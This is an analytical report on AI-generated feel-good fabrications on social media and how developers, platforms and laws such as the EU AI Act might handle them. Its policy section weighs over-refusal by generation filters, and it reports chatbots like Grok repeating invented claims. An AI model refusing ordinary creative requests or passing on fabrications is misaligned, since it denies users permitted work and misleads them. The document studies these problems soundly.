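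AI-generated content was about three times as common on the repurposed channels as on ordinary ones (6.6% against 2.2%). Cuevas and colleagues suspect this is mostly because new owners use AI as a cheap way to fill channels they have just acquired, rather than because people grow channels with AI and then repurpose them. They could detect AI only where a channel disclosed it.

Neither study separates uplifting accounts from the rest, and there is no comparable estimate for Facebook. DiResta and Goldstein found that 50 of 125 pages (40%) had been renamed, but they went looking for suspicious pages. Their figure is also the share of AI image pages that used to have another name, whereas the bait theory depends on how many feel-good pages later become something else. Counting name changes would miss some of those pages, because an owner can keep a page's name and post less about rescued dogs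 and more about politics.

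## Who is harmed, and how much

If few pages ever turn to fraud or politics, any serious objection to them has to be about the posts themselves, and many of these look harmless. For example, someone who believes the made-up story that Nigel Farage saved 47 dogs probably just enjoyed reading it.

### The case that they do little damage

*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede et al., 2026) argues that people want more content than humans can supply. A story for fans of one minor footballer, for example, would have too few readers to pay for a writer. AI brings the cost close to zero, so the story becomes worth making. The paper also compares slop with kitsch. In 1939, the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's pictures and the songs of Tin Pan Alley as formulaic commercial products. Rockwell now has his own museum, and the songs are known as the Great American Songbook.

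Many readers also aren't fooled. The local newspaper Brooklyn Paper reported that one reader commented, "Fake, I am pretty sure," on a false story about the singer Neil Diamond paying for homeless shelters in Brooklyn. Time spent on stories about imaginary dogs also leaves less time for stories about false cures or invented riots.

This defence is probably right about a lot of posts. If a picture of an impossible wood carving cheers someone up, it is hard to see what harm it has done. But Kommers and colleagues present no data on what readers get out of slop, and their examples of its uses include propaganda for dictators, so slop can serve a social function without being good for society. A story labelled as fiction could also meet the demand they describe. If readers would enjoy the dog story less with that label, part of their enjoyment came from believing it had really happened, and the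 page deceived them about that.

The argument about attention depends on what people would have read instead. It also assumes that pleasant falsehoods keep readers away from worse ones, but the same pages often publish both. WAMC's *The Bills traded for who* (2026) describes pages aimed at fans of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, where readers left condolences for an invented staff member who supposedly died breaking up a bar fight. Another false report, of a massive fire in western New York, scared a reader with relatives in the area for a few minutes.

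### People credited with things they didn't do

Even an invented compliment can hurt the person it is attributed to. In June 2025, the American sports journalist Jemele Hill found a Facebook post falsely claiming she had called the basketball player Angel Reese the next Michael Jordan. The quote evidently infuriated people who disliked one or both women. Hill received a flood of hateful messages, many of them racist, according to the sports media website Awful Announcing.

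Invented opinions seem to cause more trouble than invented gifts. Front Office Sports (2026) reported that the football player George Kittle, one of the supposed donors after the Texas floods, had to deny a quote belittling Charlie Kirk because of the "wild messages" he was getting. The false report that he had given $15 million gave people much less reason to be angry with him.

A made-up donation could still make a real donor look stingy. In other flood stories, the country singer Morgan Wallen gave $30 million. Eurovision News Spotlight's *No, Morgan Wallen did not donate $30m for Texas flood relief* reports that his representative denied this and said they were still deciding how best to help. Wallen had given $500,000 after Hurricane Helene. The same amount again would have been a sixtieth of what fans who believed the story expected. But there is no sign that anyone thought less of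 him because of the story.

### Warren Spahn and the law on false praise

The baseball pitcher Warren Spahn sued over a children's biography of him, *The Warren Spahn Story*. Its author, Milton Shapiro, had never interviewed Spahn, his family or any player who knew him, and worked mainly from press clippings. Shapiro wrote that Spahn urged on his men under fire at the bridge at Remagen in the Second World War and won a Bronze Star. The Army had told Shapiro that Spahn didn't earn the medal in combat, although it warned that its records weren't completely accurate.

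The trial judge, Jacob Markowitz, called these heroics a "gross nonfactual and embarrassing distortion". They could embarrass Spahn because anyone who had served with him might have wondered whether he had made up the medal himself. The dog story could similarly embarrass a politician if voters suspected his staff of planting it.

But the book also showed Spahn frantic with worry during his wife's pregnancy and "obviously on the verge of a breakdown", so his case doesn't settle whether someone can win a lawsuit over flattery alone.

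Spahn sued under section 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbids using a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. He didn't have to show damage to his reputation. Courts had made exceptions for news and factual biography, but in *Spahn v. Julian Messner, Inc.*, a unanimous Court of Appeals held that these exceptions didn't protect a substantially fictitious biography (Keating, 1966).

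In May 1967, the U.S. Supreme Court set that judgment aside in *Julian Messner, Inc. v. Spahn* and told the New York court to reconsider. It had recently ruled in *Time, Inc. v. Hill* that a family suing Life magazine over a false account of their ordeal had to prove that the magazine knew the account was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Keating (1967), in *Spahn v. Julian Messner, Inc.*, then held that public figures must prove the same, and also that the falsehoods are substantial. Shapiro's side had admitted using invented dialogue and imaginary incidents, so Spahn won again, by four votes to two. He kept his $10,000 in damages and the ban on the book.

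Both dissenting judges had sided with Spahn the year before, but they now thought that fiction about a public figure should be lawful "if not actually damaging". This is essentially the argument that feel-good fabrications are harmless.

American law has three main kinds of claim that might apply to false praise. The table shows how each would probably apply to the dog story in an American court.

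| Claim | What the person must show | Would it cover the dog story? |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false statement damaged their reputation | No, because the story improves Farage's reputation |
| False light | The publisher knowingly or recklessly gave a false impression of them that a reasonable person would find highly offensive | Probably not, because few people would be highly offended to be called kind to dogs |
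| Appropriation of name or likeness | Someone used their name or likeness for their own benefit | Possibly, because the page uses Farage's name and face to attract readers |

The last two definitions follow the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, as quoted in SeltzerWiki's *False Light and Publicity*. State laws vary, and several states have rejected false light claims altogether, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

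Spahn's claim belongs in the last row. Content farms probably meet Keating's test of knowing falsehood, since an operator who tells the same story about Peyton Manning and Farage can hardly have believed both versions. Finding the operator would be harder than showing that they knew the story was false.

### Real rescuers

On 14 December 2025, gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed at least 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them and was shot. Within hours, a website credited the rescue to "Edward Crabtree", supposedly a local IT worker. Neither Crabtree nor the reporter named on the article exists, and the website's domain was registered on the day of the attack, according to AAP's *Fake hero and AI lies*. One post on X naming Crabtree got over 2,000 reposts (Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online*).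 X's chatbot, Grok, also repeated the name, according to Australian Financial Review's *The 5 fake Bondi attack stories spread by AI and social media* (2025).

Al Ahmed soon got the credit he deserved. DW's *Fake news spreads after Bondi Beach shooting* (2025), published the next day, reports that a government minister had confirmed his name and that the state premier had visited him in hospital. Few rescuers have video footage and a government to back them up, so a less prominent rescuer might find it much harder to correct the record. It isn't clear whether AI wrote the Crabtree article or whether its author wanted money.

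### Families of the dead

Photographs of Branson Blevins, the boy who died of leukaemia in 2025, have appeared in many stories besides the one about Farage. Atkinson (2026), in *Dying boy's photos exploited to trick Australian social media users*, lists near-identical posts in which the hospital visitor was Prince William, the singer Tom Jones, the rapper Lil Wayne or an Australian rugby league coach. Someone had also used AI to alter some of the pictures. Atkinson doesn't report how Branson's family felt about this.

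Pages also used the death of a five-year-old girl who was allegedly murdered in Alice Springs in April 2026. *Girl's death exploited by AFL disinformation pages* (Banfield, 2026) reports that a supposed fan page for the Brisbane Lions, an Australian rules football team, claimed the players were donating their entire salaries to a fund for her family. The fund doesn't exist. The page also published a fake image of the girl hugging the player Lachie Neale and a letter she had supposedly written to him. Anyone who knew the family and believed the story could have assumed the family no longer needed help.

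After the Bondi attack, a page called Swim Aquatics invented an interview in which the Jewish community leader Alex Ryvchin remembered his friend Rabbi Eli Schlanger, one of the victims. In it, Ryvchin said the two men had promised to look after each other's families (Elmas, 2025, *Fake quotes fuel Bondi Beach attack disinformation*). The words were kind, but they attributed to Ryvchin a promise to a dead friend that he apparently never made.

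A fraud case suggests how relatives may feel. Two days after Lexi and Joseph Copley's four-month-old daughter died, Lexi learned that a scammer was using videos of the baby in hospital to ask for donations. The discovery "sent me spiraling", she told a local television station, as quoted in The Independent's *Family heartbroken to learn their NICU videos are being used by scammers* (2026). A celebrity story that doesn't ask for money may be less upsetting, but a parent would still see a stranger using their dead child's picture.

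### Charities and shelters

The best-documented practical harm is to animal shelters, although it comes mostly from sad stories. In August 2026, an AI video showed an 81-year-old woman named Eleanor giving up her golden retriever, Duke, at the Oregon Humane Society because her care home wouldn't take pets. One copy got 62,700 likes. Willamette Week's *That Video of an Older Woman Surrendering Her Dog* (2026) reports that the shelter received calls from worried people, many of whom wanted to adopt Duke. Staff had to answer the calls and make their own video explaining that the dog didn't exist.

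Similarly, the shelter in San Jose received hundreds of calls from across the country after false claims that its dogs were about to be put down, according to KTVU's *AI-altered dog photos fuel online euthanasia scam targeting South Bay animal lovers*. Its deputy director told Phan that the calls took time and resources away from other animals. The story of the 47 dogs would probably generate fewer calls, because its dogs are already safe and its shelter is usually fictional.

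Cheerful stories can mislead charities too. Foster Love, which helps young people leaving foster care, believed a false report that the football player Travis Kelce had donated a house to its cause, and celebrated on social media (YourTango's *AI Falsely Claimed Travis Kelce Donated A House To The Homeless* (2025)). Another player later made a real donation of this kind, according to Good Good Good's *After an AI-generated story about Travis Kelce donating a house*. The fake story may have inspired the gift, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

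Lost donations could be a much larger cost, but the evidence is thin. Los Angeles County Animal Care and Control's *AI-Altered Animal Images Pose Public Safety Risk, DACC Warns* says fake images divert money and volunteers from real animals, but gives no figures. In Tuquero's article on the Texas floods, an academic argued that invented gifts can make public aid seem unnecessary. Both claims are plausible, though an appealing story might also prompt someone to donate to a real shelter.

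Advertisers lose control over where their money goes. Investigators have documented this misdirected spending, but not a company losing customers because of it.

### The historical record

In May 2025, Israeli journalists noticed Facebook pages posting short biographies and AI-generated portraits of children said to have been killed in the Holocaust. Most of the biographies were false. Provereno's *Holocaust for Sale* (2025) found nearly a dozen such pages. Many of the names came from the database of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, but the pages invented the dates and added touching details, such as a child playing chess with a grandfather. One supposed victim was Bluma Kestenberg, born in Kraków in 1928. The database has two women with similar names, born elsewhere in 1889 and 1909.

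These posts are sad, but like many feel-good stories, they offer readers a sentimental closeness to a stranger. The OECD's *AI-Generated Holocaust Images Cause Distress and Distort History on Social Media* (2025) lists distress to survivors and families among the effects. The Auschwitz museum called the posts a falsification of history, and its deputy press secretary warned that people could use the fake victims to claim that the real ones were invented too. Provereno doesn't cite a case of a denier doing so.

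Inventing an admirable life can also distort local history. A page called Kiwi Proudly, which gained 41,000 followers within weeks, told an inspiring story about a nonexistent Auckland University professor, Dr Pita Faleolo, a Samoan who had supposedly worked his way up to the post. In Samoa News Hub's *Fake Historical Posts Are Booming*, the historian Tony Brunt complains that the large number of such posts is driving genuine researchers away from historical discussion on Facebook.

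AI systems can pass these fabrications on. Google's AI repeated the claims about Neil Diamond's shelters before noting that they were in doubt, and Grok repeated the name of the false hero at Bondi. So someone who asks a chatbot to check a story may get the same story back.

### Doubt about real kindness

A broader worry is that people who keep seeing invented good deeds will stop believing in real ones. Writers sometimes link this to the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by calling real evidence fake once fakes are common. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term with wrongdoing in mind, such as a politician who dismisses a genuine incriminating video as a deepfake.

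In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel tested whether this works. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in a German online study a real video of one of two American politicians slurring their words, and said the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read an invented response in which the politician either apologised or claimed the video was a deepfake. The average ratings below use scales from 1 to 7, where a higher score for the video means a stronger belief that someone had manipulated it.

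| | Claimed a deepfake | Apologised |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, Dade Phelan | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, Robin Comey | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video manipulated, Phelan | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video manipulated, Comey | 4.12 | 3.32 |

Lying clearly did better than apologising. But an apology also confirms the drunkenness, and in no group did the politician stay silent, so part of the gap may reflect the damage done by confessing. The researchers' own analysis also suggests this, since lying raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points overall, but only 0.20 of that, about a sixth, came through a stronger belief that the video was fake.

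Grohmann and colleagues summarise earlier experiments by Schiff and colleagues. When people read about a scandal, politicians who blamed disinformation gained more support than those who said nothing or apologised. The results for video were inconclusive.

Both sets of experiments concern scandals rather than good deeds. A politician caught drunk benefits when people doubt the evidence, but doubt about a real good deed, such as saving a dog shelter, hurts the person who did it and helps a rival, who could dismiss a genuine photograph as AI.

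The evidence on general trust is also weak. In the German study, false deepfake claims had no significant effect on trust in the media. People who thought the video was fake tended to trust the media less, but the correlation was small (−0.20), and their distrust may have come first. Grohmann and colleagues also cite research in which awareness of misinformation made people doubt accurate reports. The same could happen with stories of kindness, but these experiments don't test it.

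Some extra doubt would be healthy. One reader correctly rejected the Neil Diamond story because it appeared only on Facebook, but the same reasoning would reject a true story about a donor who avoided publicity. If nine in ten stories of quiet generosity in someone's feed are invented, a person who doubts all of them will be right nine times out of ten but unfair to the one real donor.

### Harm per post and in total

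The average post probably does very little harm, but rare harms add up over thousands of posts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one post in a thousand seriously hurts somebody. A moderator could check hundreds of posts without finding a harmful one, but a network that published 355,296, like the one Lavigne and colleagues studied, would have seriously hurt people about 355 times.

Not every harm grows in proportion to the number of posts. Someone who has already read 50 false stories about kind celebrities probably isn't much worse off after reading one more. But shelter staff lose more time with each call, and a family whose child's photograph is circulating may see it again whenever a page posts a version of the story with a new celebrity.

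The volume of fabrications may do the most harm to the historical record. A museum can correct one invented victim, but the pages Provereno studied each published 10 to 50 posts a day. Ten such pages would publish 100 to 500 posts a day, though not all about the Holocaust, while the Auschwitz museum publishes several about real victims. Someone who follows the museum to learn about those victims could still see more invented victims than real ones.

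## How generation policies could treat them

Because the average feel-good fabrication does so little harm, an AI developer that tries to stop them could easily cause more trouble for honest users than it saves anyone else. Most people who ask for a heart-warming story or picture probably have no plan to deceive anybody. Six requests show the range a policy has to deal with:

- Short story: a writer wants a story about a retired quarterback, who doesn't exist, saving a dog shelter.
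- Satire: a comedian wants a mock news report in which Nigel Farage adopts 47 dogs and gives each one a job in his party.
- Campaign advert: a candidate's staff want a realistic picture of her serving meals at a homeless shelter she has never visited.
- Memorial picture: a woman wants a picture of her late father holding the grandson he never met.
- Charity appeal: a genuine dog rescue has no good photographs and wants a picture of a thin dog in a kennel to go with its request for donations.
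- Celebrity batch: an operator wants the same story about a $3 million flood donation written for 40 different athletes.

A developer could treat all feel-good fabrications as ordinary fiction, refuse to invent good deeds by real people, judge each request by its context, mark everything its tools produce, or check accounts for bulk production. The table shows what each policy would do if it worked as intended.

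| Request | Treat as fiction | Refuse good deeds by real people | Judge by context | Mark everything | Check the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short story | Write | Write | Write | Write and mark | Allow |
| Satire | Write | Refuse | Write | Write and mark | Allow |
| Campaign advert | Make | Refuse | Refuse or add a visible label | Make and mark | Allow |
| Memorial picture | Make | Unclear | Make | Make and mark | Allow |
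| Charity appeal | Make | Make | Add a visible label | Make and mark | Allow |
| Celebrity batch | Write | Refuse | Refuse | Write and mark | Investigate |

Only the account check stops the celebrity batch without affecting the other five requests. But it doesn't stop the campaign advert, which could mislead voters with a single picture.

### Treating everything as fiction

A developer could allow requests for feel-good fabrications on the grounds that people often use AI models to invent things, and someone who asks for a made-up story knows it isn't true. If that person later posts the story as news, they are responsible for the lie. Under this policy, the developer doesn't have to turn anyone away or decide which acts of kindness really happened. Current models mostly behave this way already, judging by how rarely they refuse to write false news.

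But whether something is fiction also depends on what its readers know. The European Commission (2026) applies this test in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. Realistic AI images and videos get a lighter labelling rule if they belong to a work that is "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional to the people who see it. If a piece is both creative and informative, the ordinary rule applies. By the same test, the quarterback story is fiction and the celebrity batch isn't, even if the sentences are nearly identical.

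Fiction can also stop looking like fiction once the user shares it, as happened when someone copied the AI film about Evelyn and her dog Snowbell without its disclaimer. A developer could reasonably accept that risk for a single story. Generating the same donation story about 40 athletes is harder to defend, because few novelists would need that.

### Refusing invented good deeds by real people

Under this policy, a model would treat flattering inventions about real people much as it treats defamatory ones. The rule is short, and a filter can recognise the famous name in the request. The policy would have covered the story of Farage's dogs, the Texas flood donations and most of the celebrity templates.

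It would also block a lot of honest work. The comedian couldn't get his sketch, and a press officer announcing a genuine gift, such as the National Football League's donation after the Texas floods, might have to prove to a chatbot that the gift was real. The memorial picture is borderline, since a grandfather's hug may not count as a good deed.

The number of innocent requests makes this worse. The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that users make 1,000,000 requests for inspirational material and that 1% of these, or 10,000, are abusive. A filter catches 90% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones:

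abusive requests stopped = 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000

innocent requests stopped = 990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500

The filter blocks 58,500 requests, and only about 15% of them are abusive. Making it better at catching abuse would hardly help, because even a perfect catch rate would stop only another 1,000 abusive requests and still block the same 49,500 innocent ones. To block no more innocent requests than abusive ones, the filter would have to flag only about 0.9% of innocent requests instead of 5%.

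The result also depends on how common abuse is. If 10% of the requests were abusive, the same filter would stop 90,000 abusive requests and 45,000 innocent ones. A developer would therefore need to know roughly how many of its users run content farms to judge whether the filter was worth having.

Even 9,000 is probably too high an estimate of the benefit. An operator whose request fails can ask for a story about a quarterback called John Smith and then replace the name, as content farms already do between versions. Pictures are harder to adapt, so the rule might work better for images than for text. But it would not affect stories about unknown people, such as the girl at the police dog auction.

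### Judging each request by its context

A more flexible approach would depend on whether the person or event is real, whether the user wants to present the story as fact, and whether the result is used to seek money or votes. The campaign advert meets all three conditions, and the short story meets none. The satire involves a real person but wouldn't fool many readers if the joke is obvious enough.

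This policy comes closest to addressing what makes a fabrication deceptive, and it gives the developer options besides refusal. The model could put a visible label on the campaign picture, or leave blanks in a donation announcement for the user to fill in with the real amount and quote.

The Commission's guidelines suggest recognising satire and fiction by the style of the piece, where people will see it and what that audience expects. They also list some content that doesn't qualify for the lighter rule. The celebrity batch closely fits one example, images that imply celebrities took part in activities that never happened and that have no fictional or satirical purpose.

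A publisher can usually answer these questions, but a model receives only the request. The comedian and an operator could both ask for a "funny news story about Farage and some dogs", and the operator can always say it's for a novel. Searching the web first is only a partial solution, because the system Khan and colleagues tested with web search also rejected many requests about real events.

The test about money and votes has a bigger problem, because the dog story asks readers for neither. The page earns money from adverts. The charity appeal does ask for money, so the test would make the model more suspicious of a genuine dog rescue than of the content farm. The test may still be useful against fake shelters, which need donations. Against ordinary feel-good fabrications, the model would have to rely on whether the person is real and whether the story is meant as fact.

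### Marking everything

A developer can avoid all these judgements by marking everything its tools produce, whether kind or cruel, true or false. All six users still get what they asked for, and platforms and fact-checkers can look for the mark.

Lawmakers have mostly chosen this approach. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that offer AI generators to mark their output in a way software can read. People who use AI professionally must put visible labels on deep fakes. These users must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless someone has properly reviewed it, including its facts, and a named person or company takes editorial responsibility.

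The EU amended the Act shortly before these rules began. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July and postponed some other deadlines, but not the start of Article 50. However, generators already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

The Act's definition of a "deep fake" covers AI images, audio and video that closely resemble existing people, places, things, events or "entities" and that someone could wrongly take for genuine. It doesn't mention harm. The Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, and "entities" to include animals, so a realistic picture of an invented woman with an invented dog can be a deep fake. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't, because no such thing could plausibly exist. The publisher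 doesn't need to have intended to deceive anyone.

Under the EU rules, the generator should put a machine-readable mark on the output of all six requests, but only some need a visible label. The short story doesn't, because it isn't meant to inform the public. If the comedian adds a realistic picture of Farage and the joke is obvious, a discreet label is enough. The campaign advert needs an ordinary label, and so does the charity's picture if the dog looks real. The woman with the memorial picture doesn't have to add a label, because the rules exempt purely personal use. The operator of the celebrity batch must label any realistic pictures, because regularly making money from them counts as professional activity.

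The European Commission says the duty also covers publishers outside the EU who foresee an audience there, including those who post deep fakes on the open internet. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. It would be hard to collect a fine from someone in Hanoi who runs a page under a false name.

The AI Act also doesn't require platforms that only distribute other people's posts to keep the marks or help users detect AI content, though the Commission strongly encourages them to do both. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and lists prominent markings on realistic fakes as one way to do so.

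### California, China and India

California's AI Transparency Act also began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the state changed it on 30 September with immediate effect. The new version, described in Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), covers every generator that the public can use in California, while the original covered only those with more than a million monthly users. Companies must still put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, but they no longer have to offer users the option of a visible one.

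Readers will therefore depend on platforms to find the hidden marks and show them. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) says large platforms must start doing this on 1 January 2027, although lawmakers were considering changes to those duties in August. Companies that break the law face penalties of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Another change the governor approved on 30 September prohibits deleting a digital watermark, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

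The Californian law doesn't cover text, which leaves a large gap for feel-good fabrications. In the Farage post, the picture shows a man with a dog, and the claims about the shelter, the trucks and the plaques are all in the caption. A hidden mark could show that AI made the picture, but the law wouldn't require one on the caption, even if an operator used the same tool to write it.

China has required platforms to review and label AI content since September 2025, according to Indicator. That puts the duty on the companies that decide what readers see. By March 2026, other places, including India, South Korea and Vietnam, had approved labelling rules or were about to apply them, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

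### How well marks and labels work

Most evidence about how platforms use these marks comes from Indicator, which has tested the platforms by posting its own AI-generated images and videos. In its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or about 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but none from other companies' tools. Google and Meta often failed to label material made with their own tools.

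Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

Neither audit included Facebook, where most of the documented fabrications appear. Meta owns both Facebook and Instagram, so Instagram's result isn't encouraging, but Facebook may handle labels differently. The platforms also had strong reasons to improve after March, because the European and Californian laws were about to take effect.

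Some failures happen because companies record the same fact in different ways. Meta's AI tool adds a note to an image's metadata, using a format maintained by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram can read the note, but IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to recognise some of these images, apparently because they weren't checking that metadata field.

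Marks can also disappear before the platform reads them. Indicator found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop and uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms rely on, as did cropping. An operator who copies a picture between pages could therefore remove the metadata without trying to.

Invisible watermarks are part of the picture, so they usually survive copying better than metadata does. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a voluntary EU code under which companies combine signed metadata with other marks, so that if one is lost, others may remain. But *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) cites research in which attacks such as regenerating an image erased up to 99% of the watermark signal. Other researchers have forged watermarks to make human work look synthetic. Someone could use this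 technique to discredit a photograph of a real rescue.

The public tools for reading marks are also unreliable. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* covers 13 companies that Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at in August 2026, shortly after the new laws began to apply. Seven didn't seem to have a public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image its own AI had made.

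### The deer behind the crash barrier

Even when a platform adds a label, readers may need a fact-check. On 5 December 2026, an X user posted a video of a doe caught in a roadside crash barrier with her fawn beside her. The caption read, "this woman was the only one who stopped to help them". In the video, which lasts more than three minutes, other drivers pass by, and one says, "Not my business." The woman frees the doe with what seems to be a hydraulic tool and nurses the animals back to health. Later, she watches them cross the road with a second fawn.

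The post had a label saying the video was made with AI, but Lead Stories still checked it and concluded that the rescue wasn't real. In the video, the barrier keeps changing shape, and a two-way road becomes one-way within seconds. Five detection tools also pointed to AI. Two rated the video 73% and 86% likely to be AI-generated, and two others rated a single frame 99% and 99.9% likely. The fifth, Google's SynthID detector, found from the same frame that the video was "made or edited with Google AI".

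In this case, both kinds of mark worked. X displayed a label, and Google's watermark was still readable in one frame of a video on another company's platform. But the caption presented the rescue as real. A reader could notice the label and assume that AI had improved the footage or illustrated a true story.

The fact-check doesn't show how many people made that mistake. Lead Stories may have chosen the video because it was spreading, and many viewers may have enjoyed it without caring whether it was real. The label could also have helped some people, but a fact-check wouldn't record them. Still, the case shows why a developer can't expect an AI label to replace a correction.

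It is also a difficult case for the other policies. The woman in the video isn't famous, so refusing to depict real people doing good deeds wouldn't have stopped it. The post doesn't ask for money or votes either. Judging by context would have required some sign that the user planned to present the video as real, and the video could just as well have been for a short film.

### Synthetic doesn't mean false

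Germani and Spitale, who study information ethics at the University of Zurich, object to treating AI labels as warnings that content may be false. They argue that disinformation depends on an intention to deceive, whereas a watermark shows only which model made something. People can write lies without AI or use it to help produce accurate material, such as an animation of medical data.

They see two risks in visible labels. Labels could stigmatise honest users, who may then hide their use of AI or give it up. Readers could also start to trust anything without a label, which would be a mistake on Instagram, where the March audit found no label on 86% of the test images.

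The charity appeal shows the first problem. The rescue and its bills are real, but the picture of the dog gets the same label as one posted by a fake shelter. If the label makes readers less willing to donate, the honest charity loses donations along with the fake shelter. The label "AI illustration of a typical rescue dog" would be fairer, but a watermark doesn't give a platform enough information to write it.

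It is less clear how much labels reduce belief in true content. Germani and Spitale cite research suggesting that people see art as less authentic and valuable if AI helped to make it. This is some evidence of stigma, but people who prefer human-made art may still accept an AI picture in a true news story. In the South African experiment with AI-generated speakers, labels had no detectable effect on viewers. A proper test would put the same label on true and false stories about kindness and compare how much belief in each fell.

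Germani and Spitale prefer a short statement of what AI did and who checked the result. This would suit the charity or a newspaper. It wouldn't stop a content farm, which could write "checked by our editors" under every story about Peyton Manning. The researchers acknowledge that such statements can't work for billions of posts, and support invisible watermarks for spotting spam and other automated material in bulk.

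So their argument is strongest against visible labels on individual works. It doesn't rule out a hidden mark that platforms use as one clue among several. Under its December policy, Facebook stops recommending realistic AI posts that their creators haven't labelled. Snapchat went further in August and stopped recommending entirely AI-generated videos on Spotlight, its video feed, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* (2026). Snapchat's rule is simpler to apply, but it excludes honest AI animations from recommendation as well as fabrications like the fake deer.

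### Looking at the whole account

A content farm is easier to recognise from a hundred requests than from one. The developer could use software to replace every name, place and sum of money in a user's requests with a blank, then compare what is left. The 40 donation stories would then be almost identical. This check doesn't require anyone to decide whether a story is true or whether praise can be harmful.

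Suppose that the 10,000 abusive requests in the earlier illustration come from 50 operators who make 200 each, while ordinary users make three each. The filter that did badly on single requests would flag around 180 of each operator's requests, but at most three of any ordinary user's. A developer that investigated only accounts with at least 20 flags would almost certainly find every operator and would investigate no ordinary users.

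Some honest users also make a lot of requests. A greeting-card company that made 200 would get about ten flags on average. Only about three in a thousand such companies would reach 20 if the filter's mistakes were random, but they probably wouldn't be. A charity thanking 200 real donors might set off the same false alarm every time, so a person should review the account before the developer closes it.

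There is little good evidence on how well this works for content farms. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on accounts it has shut down, but these mostly cover covert political campaigns, scams and hacking. They show that a developer can investigate accounts and link them to each other, but they don't show how many ad-funded content farms it finds or misses.

YouTube's policy against mass-produced videos is a closer example. According to Compare the Cloud, YouTube closed 16 channels under that policy in January 2026, which together had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Judging whole channels let YouTube remove a lot of material without ruling on each video. The report doesn't include how many of the channels carried feel-good stories, and an AI developer can't see the audience as YouTube can.

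Hidden marks could make this kind of check easier for platforms. One marked picture of a footballer with a puppy is little reason to suspect the page that posted it, but dozens of marked pictures on pages that share an owner and link to the same website are much more suspicious, even if nobody has checked the captions. Germani and Spitale's objection to labels on individual works wouldn't apply, because the platform would be using the marks to find automated activity.

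The main drawback is the loss of privacy. To compare requests over weeks, a developer has to keep them and let software, and sometimes staff, look through them. People tell chatbots about illnesses and family troubles, and the woman who wants a picture of her late father may not want anyone to read why. A developer could limit this by comparing only the stripped-down templates and deleting them after a short time, although it would then have less evidence if a user appealed a ban.

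Operators can also spread their requests across many accounts. If one operator used 100 accounts to make 200 requests, each account would make only two and look ordinary. The developer could look for shared payment cards or internet addresses, but it would have to link so many accounts that mistakes could affect people who merely share an office or a network.

None of this affects someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer, since the developer never sees the requests. California's law tries to address part of this problem by barring websites, starting in January 2027, from knowingly offering AI generators that lack the required hidden marks, according to Morgan Lewis. But an operator who has already downloaded such a model can keep using it, and the law doesn't cover text, including the donation stories themselves.
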